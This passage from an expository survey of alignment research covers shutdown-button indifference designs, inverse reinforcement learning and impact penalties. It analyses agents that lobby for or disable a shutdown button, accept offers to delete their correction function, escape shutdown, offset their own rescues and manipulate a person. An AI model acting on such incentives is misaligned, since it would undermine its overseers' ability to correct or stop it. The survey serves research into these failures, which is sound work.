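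Holtman fixes this by adding a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the reward attainable after a press would fall below a threshold. With this term, the agent gives up the car and builds the stoppable line. The threshold determines how much an agent should give up to remain stoppable, and Holtman lists maintaining the necessary equipment as a sixth desideratum. This requires an exception to the fifth, because the agent now departs slightly from normal work. The penalty also covers only what $R_S$ measures, which in the example is finished cars, so a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines can be unstoppable without triggering it. Holtman expects that advanced agents would usually prefer sub-agents they can redirect, for reasons of their own.

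The design has several other limitations. The agent still plans as if nobody will press the button, and in one simulation it upgraded the petrol line immediately before the button was pressed and never used it. The agent pressed or disabled the button if doing so raised production by even 1 per cent, so the designers must make sure that touching the button lowers the agent's utility. No correction helps if something in the world can rewrite the agent. Holtman includes an imaginary cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars for deleting its correction function. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for such changes, it refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars.

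The most instructive condition came from the proof, which Holtman could not complete without assuming that the world reacts in the same way whichever reward function is in the agent's core. Holtman then asked, as the teacher in Lakatos would have, whether an agent could profit from making this assumption false. It could, by building a device that inspects the core and sabotages electric car production if it finds $R_S$ there. The real agent's core holds the combined function, so the device goes off only in the imagined world in which the agent computes $V(R_S)$. The agent subtracts $V(R_S)$ in calculating its compensation, so the imagined sabotage makes the compensation larger, and the agent starts lobbying for an early press of the button to collect it. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had expected this kind of trouble from a minus sign. The repaired function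 keeps the combined function in the imagined agent's core too, so the device has nothing to detect.

Holtman concludes that the agent meets all six desiderata under the stated conditions, but the argument that it will not touch the button depends on physical design and on a normal reward that gives the agent no reason to touch it. Indifference also gives an agent no reason to tell its operators what they would need to know to decide whether to press the button, which is a weakness of these methods under shutdown instructability, a later definition. In the 2020 version, Holtman reports a case from a companion paper in which an agent provably satisfies all six desiderata and still does some "lobbying for other reasons".

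## Inferring what people want: why behaviour fits any reward function, 2000 to 2026

All the indifference designs take the agent's normal utility function as given, although the programmers in the 2015 model do not fully trust theirs. A designer could try to get a better one by watching people and inferring what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) formalises this. It looks for the reward function behind a person's policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns high reward under a given reward function. The reward function is more useful than a copy of the policy if the machine has to outperform the person, or act in situations where it never saw the person act.

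### A reward of zero fits everyone

Ng and Russell formally stated the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. The obvious criterion for a correct reward function is that the observed policy is optimal for it, meaning that no other policy would have earned more. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a reward function that is zero everywhere always meets this criterion, because every policy then earns the same.

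Suppose Dana never smokes at home and always smokes at parties. With two situations and two choices, four policies are possible. If smoking and abstaining are worth 0 in both situations, all four policies are equally good, so this reward meets the criterion that Dana's policy be optimal. The criterion does exclude some rewards, such as one that gives 1 for smoking at home and 0 for everything else. But the zero reward meets it whoever is observed, even a chain-smoker. A robot that has learned this reward is a useless satisfier because it has no reason to help Dana with anything.

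Ng and Russell proposed picking the best reward function among those that fit. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe the method. It selects the function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the largest total margin. A function that is zero everywhere has a margin of 0. Multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies its margin by ten, so the search needs an upper limit on rewards. A penalty on large rewards, weighted by a number λ, favours functions that are zero in most places.

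In a simplified version, each of Dana's choices has its own reward between −1 and 1 and has no effect on what happens later. The score of a reward function is then

$$\sum_{s}\big[R(s,\text{done})-R(s,\text{not done})\big]-\lambda\sum_{s,a}|R(s,a)|.$$

The zero reward scores 0. A reward of 1 for whatever Dana does and −1 for whatever she doesn't do has a margin of 2 in each situation, so it scores 4 − 4λ. This is the highest possible score if λ is below 1, but the zero reward scores highest if λ is above 1.

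The selected reward function rewards everything Dana does, although there is less scope for this in Ng and Russell's version, where rewards depend only on the state. Even if Dana has been trying to quit smoking for years and gives in when her friends light up, the method infers that she wants to smoke at parties, because it assumes her behaviour is optimal.

Many later methods allow for mistakes. They assume Boltzmann rationality, under which a person takes better actions more often:

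$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. This model allows for random mistakes, but people also repeat the same ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes random noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias is no better, because an observer who thinks the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student loves writing through the night. A machine trying to help could then delete the draft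 so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### People as planner-reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming any particular degree of rationality. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

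Armstrong and Mindermann also make the observer's task as easy as they can. Their observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. More observation would therefore add nothing, and the observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward. Compatibility is the formal criterion for a correct split.

They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. To see this, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So Dana's behaviour is compatible with a wish never to smoke, a wish to smoke only at home, and any other reward function. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. An observer can therefore choose almost any account of Dana's rationality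 and find preferences that fit the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "no free lunch" result, after theorems in optimisation which show that no method has an advantage without assumptions about the problem. They also see it as a case of David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. In probability terms, an observer who wants to know how likely π is, given *R*, must average over planners, which requires a prior over them.

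To say how much harm this ignorance can do, they use regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi,R)=V_R^{*}-V_R^{\pi},$$

where $V_R^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of π under *R*, and $V_R^{*}$ is the highest attainable. They take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy π the agent follows,

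$$\max_{R}\text{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\pi',R}\text{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

So the agent can never rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. One can see why by pairing each reward function with its negative. Changing the sign of *R* turns the best policy into the worst, so

$$\text{Reg}(\pi,R)+\text{Reg}(\pi,-R)=\max_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}-\min_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}.$$

The right-hand side is the regret of the worst policy under *R*. At least one of the two terms on the left must be half of that regret or more, including for the *R* that makes the right-hand side largest.

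Suppose a robot has to decide whether to fetch Dana's cigarettes without knowing whether fetching them is worth 1 and leaving them −1, or the reverse. The wrong choice has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case, and by the bound, the robot cannot guarantee anything lower.

### Three ways to misread Dana

An observer is unlikely to pair an arbitrary reward function with a planner that ignores it. But Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of planners and reward functions that fit the observed behaviour, are easy to describe, and are bad in different ways.

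The first pair combines a reward of zero with an indifferent planner, which returns Dana's policy whatever the reward. If this pair is correct, Dana wants nothing and acts out of something like habit.

The second pair uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In each situation, the reward function gives 1 for doing what Dana does and 0 for anything else. At home, abstaining has reward 1 and smoking 0, so the planner abstains. At a party the rewards are reversed, so it smokes. Under this pair, Dana is perfectly rational.

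The third pair reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what Dana does and 0 for anything else. The two reversals cancel, so the policy is the same, but this pair implies that Dana always acts against her own preferences.

The last row of the table adds the pair that her friends might propose.

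| Planner | Reward at home (abstain / smoke) | Reward at a party (abstain / smoke) | Behaviour with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns Dana's policy whatever the reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Any |
| Takes the highest reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Abstain at home, smoke at parties |
| Takes the lowest reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Smoke at home, abstain at parties |
| Takes the highest reward at home, copies friends at parties | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Never smoke |

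All four pairs predict exactly what Dana does, but they would lead a robot to treat her very differently. The first reward function gives the robot no reason to do anything, so the first pair is a useless satisfier. With the second, the robot will offer her cigarettes at parties, which is harmful if she would like to stop. With the third, it will bring them to her at home, which makes that pair a harmful satisfier. The second is the most tempting mistake of the three because it looks like respect for her choices.

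### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists constantly face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference, known as Occam's razor, is enough to overcome other no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns whether it also works for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Take any pair (*p*, *R*) compatible with a person's policy π. A program that outputs the pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to output π. So π cannot be much more complex than the pair. In the other direction, a program that outputs π needs only a few more instructions to output one of the three degenerate pairs. It can attach a zero, or wrap π in a function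 that returns 1 when an action agrees with π and 0 when it does not. Putting the two steps together gives

$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\;\le\;K(p,R)+c$$

for every compatible pair, where *K* is the complexity and the constant *c* covers the extra instructions. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and *c* is 200. Each of the three degenerate pairs then takes at most 1,000,200 bits, so all of them are close to the minimum.

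Similarly, if (*p*, *R*) is compatible, so is (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* is the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before planning. The two minus signs add very little code, so even if an observer found the right pair for Dana, there would be another of nearly the same length in which she wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable pair, the one that agrees with human judgements about who is being irrational and when, is much longer than the degenerate pairs, for three reasons. First, it has to contain many numbers about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must get such differences right in every situation, whereas in the degenerate pairs people lose nothing, or lose the same amount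 at every step. Second, judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and within one person from day to day, so anyone who splits a policy in one particular way adds information that is not in the policy. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked, without success, for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

If this is right, an observer who prefers short explanations will choose a degenerate pair. In a short talk on the paper, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision anyone ever made was the best possible one.

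The argument combines theorems with a conjecture. Theorem 1 and the compatibility of the three pairs are proved. The claims about the lengths of these pairs and of a negated pair are also proved, but only for a "*c*-reasonable" programming language, in which the constructions add at most *c* bits. Whether *c* is small depends on the language. One can invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. An object's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter met the same obstacle with priors for AIXI, and there is no settled definition of a natural programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann can point out that ordinary programming languages express a sign change or a search for the largest number in a few characters. They only conjecture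 that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They could hardly prove it, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would solve most of the original problem.

One possible repair is to count running time as well as length, but this does not rule out the first pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. The second pair looks slower, because evaluating its reward function means running Dana's whole policy once for each possible action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the second and third pairs become fast if planners may read the reward function's source code, because the planner can then detect the wrapper and run the policy inside it just once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, also fails, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial.

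Another suggestion is to require planner and reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three pairs, but a pair that combines two of them, applying one in half of all situations and the other in the rest, can still meet the requirement. Under such a pair, Dana would be indifferent at home and perfectly rational at parties. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most suggestions of this kind they have heard are based only on a wish to escape the theorem, not on an understanding of planners and rewards. Lakatos would have called this monster-barring. Excluding the three original pairs takes only a couple of bits, but slightly less degenerate pairs come next, and anyone who keeps excluding them eventually has to specify the correct pair by hand.

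### Objections to the simplicity argument

An obvious objection to the conjecture is that the reasonable pair may itself be the shortest way to generate the policy. People have wants and act on them with limited skill, so a short program for Dana's behaviour might well contain her wants and her limitations as separate parts. If so, the degenerate pairs, which contain the policy, would also contain the reasonable pair, plus a little extra code. They would then be slightly longer than the reasonable pair, and Occam's razor would pick the right one.

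On this view, none of the three reasons given for the conjecture is enough. The reasonable pair may be very complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy, which may be just as complex. The pair may contain more information than the policy, but every program contains more information than its output. Physicists have not found a complete theory either, but few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

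A physical theory similarly splits the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. One could instead combine empty initial conditions with the law "and then everything happens exactly as it did", or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. These splits are as degenerate as the indifferent planner, and just as simple to build from the history. If the argument about planners were sound, it might seem to prove that we cannot find the laws of nature by favouring simple theories.

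The best answer to the first point relies on the table of biases. From a reasonable pair one can calculate how far a person falls short of their own aims in every situation, so a program for the pair is, with a few more instructions, also a program for both the policy and this table. Such a program can be as short as one for the policy alone only if some short procedure computes the table from the policy's shortest program. Nobody has found such a procedure, but the objector can fairly reply that this is weak evidence, because nobody has found the shortest program for a human being either. Who is right depends on a fact of psychology. If brains contain something that works like a reward function, with separate machinery for pursuing it, the objector may be right. If behaviour comes from many interacting parts, the shortest program will not divide naturally into wanting and planning, and somebody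 will have to decide which parts count as what the person wants.

The parallel with physics holds only in part. A physicist can use either of two theories that agree about everything that happens and everything that would happen. The four readings of Dana also agree about everything she does and would do, but a robot has to choose between them because it will act on the reward function. The negated pair is also a problem for the objector, because the shorter of two opposite pairs need not be the right one. A prior that halves a theory's weight with each extra bit might still make a "nearly as short" pair much less likely, since ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. But "maximise reward" and "minimise cost" are equally long, and the length of a program does not show whether a number inside it stands for something the person seeks or avoids.

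NeurIPS, which published Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* in 2018, also released three reviews of the paper. The first reviewer complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on humans, and that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. Experiments could bear on the paper's conjecture, but they would not affect its theorems, which already assume that the observer has complete data. The remark about performance is fair if a machine only has to imitate a person, but it does not help if the machine has to act on what the person wants.

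The third reviewer pointed out that the no-free-lunch theorem was essentially Everitt and colleagues' result, with the planner replacing the corrupted reward, and that the simplicity argument was the real contribution. The reviewer also objected to the submitted version's assumption that the reasonable pair contained extra information equal to five times an unknown constant. The five seemed chosen to make the proof work. After the authors' response, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the score. The released version omits the five and presents this step as a conjecture.

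### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. If Dana says she wants to stop smoking, her statement is one more action in her policy, and an observer who believes her is assuming that what she says is a better guide to her wants than what she does at parties.

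Instead of choosing one pair, a designer could let an agent consider several, weighted by probability. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how this can be dangerous if the agent can influence the person. Suppose Dana's life is worth 10 by the reward function that is almost certainly right. If a robot manipulated her into spending her days tapping on a table, her life would be worth 9.5 by that function. But the robot gives a probability of 1 per cent to the hypothesis that she really wants whatever she pursues after the manipulation. Under that hypothesis, her life would be worth 100, because tapping is so easy. The manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, which is more than 10, so the robot manipulates her.

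An observer could also examine how the person reaches a decision. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a full house and calls. Either she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to flatter Bob by losing and has judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her reward function in one case is the negative of the other. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when the estimate is high or low. Theorem 1 does not exclude this method, because it uses more information than her policy. But the observer must know that a variable named "probability of winning" really represents that, which is hard to establish for a program and much harder for a brain.

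Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This excludes planners that change arbitrarily from task to task, but not the negated pair, since somebody who maximises a reward everywhere also minimises its negative everywhere. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, the observer can learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer the rewards in the rest. This excludes a planner that minimises reward, because it would not match the person's behaviour in the known tasks. Assuming that the person is close to optimal also excludes that planner, but not the greedy reading of Dana, who is exactly optimal if the reward is for doing whatever she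 does.

They tested both approaches on simulated agents moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Learning the bias gave better results than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network they used as a planner was less accurate than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, agents would need a mixture of data and knowledge about human biases. They also admit that their first assumption is strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

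### What an observer can recover with a fixed planner

Most IRL research fixes the planner in advance and asks how much behaviour reveals about the reward function. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward, and they give a solution to this problem for agents that trade reward against randomness in their actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly what remains ambiguous about the reward under this model, Boltzmann rationality and perfect optimality.

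If the person is Boltzmann-rational, an observer who knows the environment and how steeply the person discounts the future can recover the reward function up to two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving, adjusted for discounting. The second redistributes reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average. Neither changes how policies rank in that environment, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless there. Optimal behaviour reveals less because someone who always takes the best option never shows how they would rank the rest, so it generally identifies the best policies but not the order of the others.

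This partial identification breaks down when the environment changes. Suppose a commuter can walk, which is worth 2, or take a bus that is late one time in ten. One reward function gives the bus ride 1 whether it is late or not. Another gives 0 for a punctual ride and 10 for a late one. Both average 1, so under both the commuter walks, and no observation in this town can tell them apart. In a town where half the buses are late, the first still gives the bus 1, but the second gives it 5, so under the second the commuter takes the bus. Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen after any change in the probabilities of moving from state to state, however small. Some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's measure allows. A change in the discount rate has the same effect, except in environments where actions make no difference.

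The guarantees also depend on having the right planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already distinguished two ways to make the planner more accurate, adding detail by hand and learning it from data. Skalse and Abate determined how much error in the planner a method can tolerate. A method that assumes perfect optimality can tolerate none. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the best policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the exact probabilities. If Dana would rather not smoke, her behaviour doesn't meet this condition, because smoking is what she does most often at parties.

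A bias can even help an observer infer what a person wants, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist reveals their preference by taking the risk and heading for the larger reward.

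## Impact penalties and the agent that does nothing, 2017 to 2020

If observers cannot be sure of inferring the right reward function, designers can try to limit the damage from a wrong one. A robot that earns reward only for clean floor has no reason to drive around a vase. Its designer could add penalties for breaking vases, breaking lamps and hurting the cat, but nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. An impact penalty instead applies to changes to the world in general. Designers hope that an agent with bad aims will do little harm if it has little effect.

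Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare two cases. An agent that crosses a room can avoid a vase in its path at the cost of a little time, but an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

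$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

The designer has to choose a baseline state $s'$ to compare the world with, a measure *d* of how far the actual state deviates from it, and a weight β. Suppose a broken vase and a few broken eggs each have a deviation of 1, and β is 5, so the penalty for breaking either is 5. Walking through the vase saves time worth 1, so the agent goes around it. An omelette is worth 50, so the agent breaks the eggs. If β were 60, the agent would not make the omelette, because the penalty would exceed the omelette's value.

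### Measuring deviation

The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi$ is the number of steps that policy π takes from *x* to *y*, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma_r=1$, this is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. The "unreachability" penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more for free.

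Relative reachability repairs this by averaging over all the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

In a room where the robot can be on the left or the right and a vase can be intact or broken, all four states are reachable from the baseline. Breaking the vase makes the two states with an intact vase unreachable, so the undiscounted deviation is 2/4 = 0.5. With two vases, breaking both makes three quarters of the states unreachable, so the second adds only half as much to the deviation as the first. Each further vase adds half as much as the one before, and the eleventh adds 1/2048. In a room full of vases, the robot would soon face almost no extra penalty for breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people care about reaching them, perhaps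 with weights learned from human feedback, but this would bring back some of the problem of inferring what people want.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure deviation by how much an agent's ability to pursue various goals changes, instead of how much the state changes. They imagine a factory robot whose designers will correct its reward function when they see it misbehave. The correction comes too late if the robot has already wrecked the equipment. Wrecked equipment and spilled paint both interfere with many goals. If the robot preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals, it will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it yet.

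Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which the designer can generate at random. For each of them, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect by taking action *a* in state *s* and pursuing $R_i$ from then on. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

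The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)},\qquad \text{Scale}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

Because of the absolute value, the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more capable. This matters when the agent is about to be switched off, after which it could pursue no goals. Escaping shutdown increases its ability to pursue almost all of them, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage escape. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing every difference can also hinder desirable changes.

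### Sixteen requirements and an idle agent

In 2018, before these experiments on AUP, Alex Turner listed sixteen requirements for an impact measure safe to use in an arbitrarily powerful agent. Rohin Shah replied with a measure that meets nearly all of them.

Suppose an agent's utility function never exceeds 1, and doing nothing has utility 0. If the penalty is 0 for doing nothing and 2 for everything else, any plan that involves acting is worth at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent does nothing. The table compares this penalty with Turner's list.

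| Requirement | A flat penalty of 2 |
|---|---|
| Goal-agnostic: works with any goal and trades it off continuously against impact | Works with any utility function of at most 1, but not continuously |
| Value-agnostic: does not depend on human values | Met |
| Representation-agnostic: gives the same result however the agent represents the world | Met |
| Environment-agnostic: works in any computable environment | Met, if the agent can do nothing there |
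| Natural kind: expresses a clear and universal concept | Not met |
| Apparently rational: needs no hacks | Doubtful |
| Scope-sensitive: penalises impact in proportion to its size | Not met literally |
| Reversibility-sensitive: penalises impact in proportion to its irreversibility | Not met literally |
| Corrigible: never makes the agent harder to correct | Met |
| Shutdown-safe: penalises plans that are dangerous if interrupted | Met, since every plan costs 2 |
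| No offsetting: gives no reason to undo changes artificially | Met, since there is nothing to undo |
| No clinginess or scapegoating: the agent neither stops other people's changes nor makes others do its work | Met |
| Predictably low-impact: designers know the limit in advance | Met |
| Dynamically consistent: gives no reason to circumvent the measure | Met, since circumventing it costs 2 |
| Plausibly efficient: can be computed at a reasonable cost | Met |
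| Robust: penalises every action with a real impact | Met |

Shah counted every requirement except "natural kind" as satisfied. Anyone who insists on a continuous trade-off can use 2 plus any impact penalty they choose. Shah conceded that the two requirements of proportion were arguable, but thought they were meant to keep the agent from choosing larger or less reversible impacts, and this agent never chooses them. One could also object that a flat penalty of 2 is the kind of hack that "apparently rational" was meant to exclude.

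Turner replied that the measure fails the list because one of the requirements is being a natural kind. That is correct, but Turner had also called this requirement subjective, whereas most of the others could be proved or checked by inspecting the design. The idle agent therefore meets nearly every requirement that anyone could check, and only a subjective judgement excludes it. Shah thought the list needed a usefulness condition, that the AI be able to do things, and Turner considered adding one. Shah's own version required the measure alone to rule out every scenario of human extinction while still allowing most of what people used AI for at the time.

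AUP can also produce an agent that does nothing. Turner's first version, also from 2018, limits the agent's impact to a multiple of the impact of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. If the reference action registers no impact, the formula would divide by zero, so Turner sets the penalty at 1.01 for every action except doing nothing. Utility is at most 1, so the agent does nothing. Turner intended this as a safety device, and proved that it also stops an agent that is certain it will be shut down before its planning period ends, whatever it does.

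In the 2019 version, the weight can have the same effect. Most of the test environments give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. The agent can then collect no more auxiliary reward, so the penalty for finishing equals the scale, and the net reward is 1 − λ. The agent gains 0.33 by finishing when λ = 0.67, but it would lose with any λ above 1, and Turner and colleagues report that it then never reaches the goal.

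They see some use in this, because a designer could start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. This gives some protection against starting too low, but as Turner had admitted of the earlier version, nobody knows which new plans a slightly larger impact budget allows until they try it.

### Whether an impact measure can ignore human values

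Shah claimed more broadly that any impact measure must depend on human values, fail to prevent some catastrophe, or prevent the AI from doing anything useful. The flat penalty doesn't depend on human values and does prevent catastrophes, but it also prevents the AI from doing anything useful.

The argument for the claim uses AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that does not depend on values would give the same result for AlphaGo in that world as in ours, so it must either permit a catastrophe there or forbid a harmless program here.

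Turner asked for an example of a terrible outcome that has little objective impact, and worried that the criticism could not be tested without one. Turner also argued that a low-impact program can beat people at Go without taking away their ability to win later, if only because they can switch it off. A single defeat would be a lasting catastrophe only for people with a goal like "never lose to a machine", and Turner thought people's actual goals are not like that. Another commenter suggested that people might have one such goal: never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner conceded that AUP does nothing about suffering inside the agent's own computations, but considered this a separate problem. Other bad things might still happen, but people should be able to recover from them.

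Shah's example shows that no measure can be useful, ignore values, and prevent everything that anyone might conceivably regard as a catastrophe, but it does not show this for the catastrophes people actually fear. Turner needs only the weaker claim that those catastrophes nearly always destroy the ability to pursue many different goals. That claim is still about what people value, so it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, although a much weaker one than a full reward function.

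Turner and Shah also disagreed about whether AUP ignores values. Turner had argued that impact measures should be value-agnostic because they are meant for cases where attempts to teach an AI human values fail. Turner expected AUP agents to avoid anything that might make people more likely to switch them off, since that would change what the agents could attain. They would therefore avoid much of what people disapprove of. Shah replied that the more AUP relies on this effect, the less value-agnostic it is.

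Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that avoiding large impacts was the main problem. He expected things to go wrong gradually, as people came to rely on AI in a world that changed too fast for them to understand. They would want AI systems to help them cope with that world, and he found it unclear in what sense the bad outcomes would have more impact than that help. Turner answered that limits on each agent might at least slow the process.

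Shah said in the discussion that the three-way claim was not proved. Turner later stopped using the list of sixteen to grade impact measures and said Shah's three conditions (objectivity, safety and usefulness) were about right. He also estimated a 25 per cent chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists.

### What each baseline rewards

Penalties that let the agent act can still give it an incentive to cause harm, and the kind of harm depends largely on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show this in two small worlds built around conveyor belts.

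In a simulated sushi restaurant, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who will eat it, and the agent's only task is to walk to a goal square. If the impact penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, it counts the eaten dish as an irreversible deviation, so the agent takes the dish off the belt on its way. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Such an agent would try to prevent any irreversible change, including those that people make on purpose.

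The fix is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. Armstrong and Levinstein had used a version of this comparison in 2017, with a world in which nobody ever switches the AI on.

This inaction baseline fails in the other world, where a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. If the penalty is 1 per step, keeping the vase safe for another 19 steps adds a penalty of 19, while putting it back on the belt adds only a few steps' worth. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

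Turner's stepwise inaction baseline fixes both faults. It compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it receives the reward. After that, the baseline contains a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The customer's meal doesn't count as a deviation either.

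The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, so the agent isn't penalized. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes the breakage. An agent could do any amount of damage this way, as long as it works slowly. The baseline can also weaken the penalty for disabling an off switch. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, when it should be around 250.

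To fix this, the agent has to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing more, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing at all. The vase breaks in only one of these futures. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later times, giving less weight to more distant ones.

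Two problems remain. The first is that an agent could build a machine that, at the press of one button, rescues the vase and later puts it back, which leaves no separate action of putting it back to penalise. Turner was unsure whether to forbid such plans, since a rule strict enough to do so might also forbid building a self-driving car. The second is that doing nothing may be harmful. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. When its actions are compared with that crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, so it has no reason to avoid doing so. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but they do not know how to define one like it without referring to the task.

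### A subagent that escapes the penalty

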